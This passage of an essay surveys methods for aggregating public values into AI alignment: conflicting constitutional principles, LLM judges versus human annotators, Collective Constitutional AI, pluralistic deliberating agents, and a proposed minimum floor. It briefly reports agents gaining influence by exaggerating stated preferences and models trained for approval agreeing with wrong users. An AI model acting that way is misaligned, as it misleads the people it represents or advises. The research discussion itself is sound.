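A developer can show the judge every principle at once instead of drawing one at random, but the judge then has to weigh them. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution itself comes from aggregating people's views about principles, and that someone must still resolve conflicts between the principles. When principles rank answers differently, their combined rankings can form a cycle, so Arrow's theorem applies to principles as it does to voters.

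Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles fail to settle which of two answers is better. They applied 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public input, to two datasets of human comparisons about safety. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better fitted each principle, if either did. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one.

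The researchers then looked at how annotators and models had chosen. Whenever two principles conflicted, they recorded which one matched the choice, and they turned these results into a ranking of principles with the same logistic formula that reward models use. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the results were:

| Judge | Chose against the principles when these agreed | Pairs of principles ranked in the opposite order to the human annotators |
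|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Reward model trained on their choices (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |

A random ranking would put about half the pairs in the opposite order. The three off-the-shelf judges, all from 2024, therefore settled conflicts quite differently from the people whose labels they might replace. Human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, while the judges mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest.

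The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely left them to use their own intuitions about harm, so Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in calling the choices in the first column arbitrary. "Agreement" could also mean that one principle favoured an answer and the other twenty favoured neither. GPT-4o both chose between the answers and decided what each principle favoured, which explains its near-perfect score.

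A strict order of priority would leave the judge less discretion, but it would let the smallest gain on the first principle outweigh any loss on the second, which again ignores how much is at stake. The human annotators didn't treat any principle as absolute.

### Can the public write the principles?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. To find statements with broad support, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65). A statement that 90% of one group and 40% of the other support scores 0.36, although it also has 65% support overall.

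This rule favours principles that both camps accept, so it tends to leave out the matters that divide them. Participants proposed one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. When two answers differ on that point, the judge must decide without guidance from the public. Anthropic reported that a model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the project included only US citizens.

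OpenAI described a similar exercise in *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided which changes to make, adopting some and declining or postponing others.

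### Sending an agent to the meeting

Few people have time to debate every rule. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Such agents could also discuss confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public. The study's 746 US participants helped to divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three procedures in random order:

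| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire participants completed after each procedure. The agents recovered 50% to 60% of the gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings people gave during the procedures. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

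The study can't show how well agents resolve conflicts between real people, because each discussion included only one real person and language models played everyone else, even in the "direct" version. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried. The ratings measure how participants felt about the process, not whether the final budget reflected each view fairly, and nobody trained a model on the results.

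Taking part also changes people's minds. Participants moved an average of 15.4% of their own budget after direct discussion and 13.9% after sending an agent. The difference is small, but an agent that argues from one short interview can't reconsider for the person it represents.

In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones, but more than giving no numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Influence varied by model too, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those on Mistral Large the least. A "Policy Writer" model redrafted the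 budget after each round under no stated voting rule, and unlike in a vote, where everyone counts equally, a person's weight depended partly on how well they had instructed their agent. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

The agents may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had them write policies in words, in 1,000 simulated discussions about governing large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares such groups with people directly. Among 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. When language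 models replayed the discussions, the figure was 85% for a chat model and 96% for a reasoning model. That task didn't concern values, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a political debate. But a developer who takes the agents' agreement as a sign of public consensus may overlook a minority that real discussion would have revealed.

### Are preferences the right target?

A deeper objection to all these methods is that what people want depends on the role in which they are asked. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that comparisons don't let annotators separate their personal preferences from their view of the public good. As a consumer, a well-off student would rather not read about the Pell Grant, but as a citizen she might think that a college-advice chatbot should tell everyone about it. If half the higher-income students judged as citizens, the vote would change from 80–20 for leaving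 the grant out to 60–40 for including it. Nobody's own needs would have changed, and the labels wouldn't show whether each student had judged as a consumer or as a citizen.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, similarly distinguish what benefits a person from what that person thinks best all things considered, including moral and legal concerns. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. A developer can use the result to learn what users would enjoy, but it is a poor guide to whether the model should write such stories, because the question left out the copyright holders' claims.

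Preference labels omit people's reasons, which matter even when there is only one user. People adapt their preferences to what seems possible, so a student who has ruled out college as too expensive may show no interest in ways to pay for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about people's values, not as the thing to satisfy. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 for an explicitly moral conception of alignment, in which an AI system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. They propose the narrower target that a system should meet the standards that suit its role. For a general chatbot, these are the standards of a good assistant, who respects the user's values and doesn't harm other people.

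On this view, RLHF already teaches standards to some extent, because an annotator who marks one answer as less harmful is applying a standard rather than stating what she would like to read. But standards don't remove disagreement. The crowdworkers who labelled posts for HateXplain also applied a standard, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. When an assistant's answers affect only its user, people who can't agree can use different systems. When the answers harm others, the rules can give people unequal say, for instance by giving copyright holders a veto or giving more weight to the annotators most directly affected by a harm.

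Negotiation still needs a rule for when it has succeeded. If everyone must consent, one person can block any change, and if a majority is enough, the process is a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could often follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, which saves time but requires someone to predict what they would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea by proposing that AI systems approximate the ideal agreement when working it out fully would take too much effort. It presents agreement as a way to stop one party from imposing its view on others, but it also lists rival accounts of what the ideal agreement should achieve, such as the greatest total benefit or a solution that nobody could reasonably reject. A developer has to choose among these accounts before approximating any of them.

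### Should some values be beyond a vote?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that a fair procedure is enough, because people can fairly agree on something harmful. They argue for fixed minimum requirements that apply whatever preferences developers aggregate. A model should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. These limits work like constraints in an optimisation problem, so user approval can't override them. A model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. It also may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would make the patient more likely to take the medicine. If no helpful answer satisfies the constraints, the model can refuse.

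Kazeev and Phan leave plenty of room for pluralism above the floor. They say models should adapt their language and manners to local custom, and should present a range of views on questions, such as the loan question, where reasonable people weigh things like individual freedom and duty to family differently.

Their case for the floor rests partly on evidence that training for approval makes models agree with users who are wrong, and partly on surveys. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most do. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that faithfully reflected local opinion could endorse both practices. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence, such as the finding that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the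 easiest way to get certain public services. People can believe this and still want it to stop.

Pluralists mostly accept that there must be limits, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. The dispute is over who sets them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite Lav Varshney's argument that developers present their own unrepresentative values as universal and impose them on a global audience. A minimum set of limits written by a few companies could do the same. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of their own minimum is judged by something other than opinion: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They add that aligning a model with "aggregate preferences" in practice means aligning it with whichever annotators the budget covered.

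That reply works best for factual accuracy and less well for the cases that make the floor seem necessary. Physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model can describe its harms accurately and honestly while still advising a parent on how to do it. To rule out that advice, a developer has to decide that the child's interests outweigh the parent's wishes, and none of the four commitments settles this. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it, but someone would still have to decide which challenges succeed.

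The floor does help with the Pell Grant. If a developer judged the chatbot by whether students found a way to pay for college, rather than by which answer they liked, the chatbot would learn to mention the grant to students who might qualify. The loan question has no such test. Whether the user should lend to his brother depends on how much he values the money, the relationship and his own peace of mind. A developer who wants one default answer still has to choose between people who weigh these differently.
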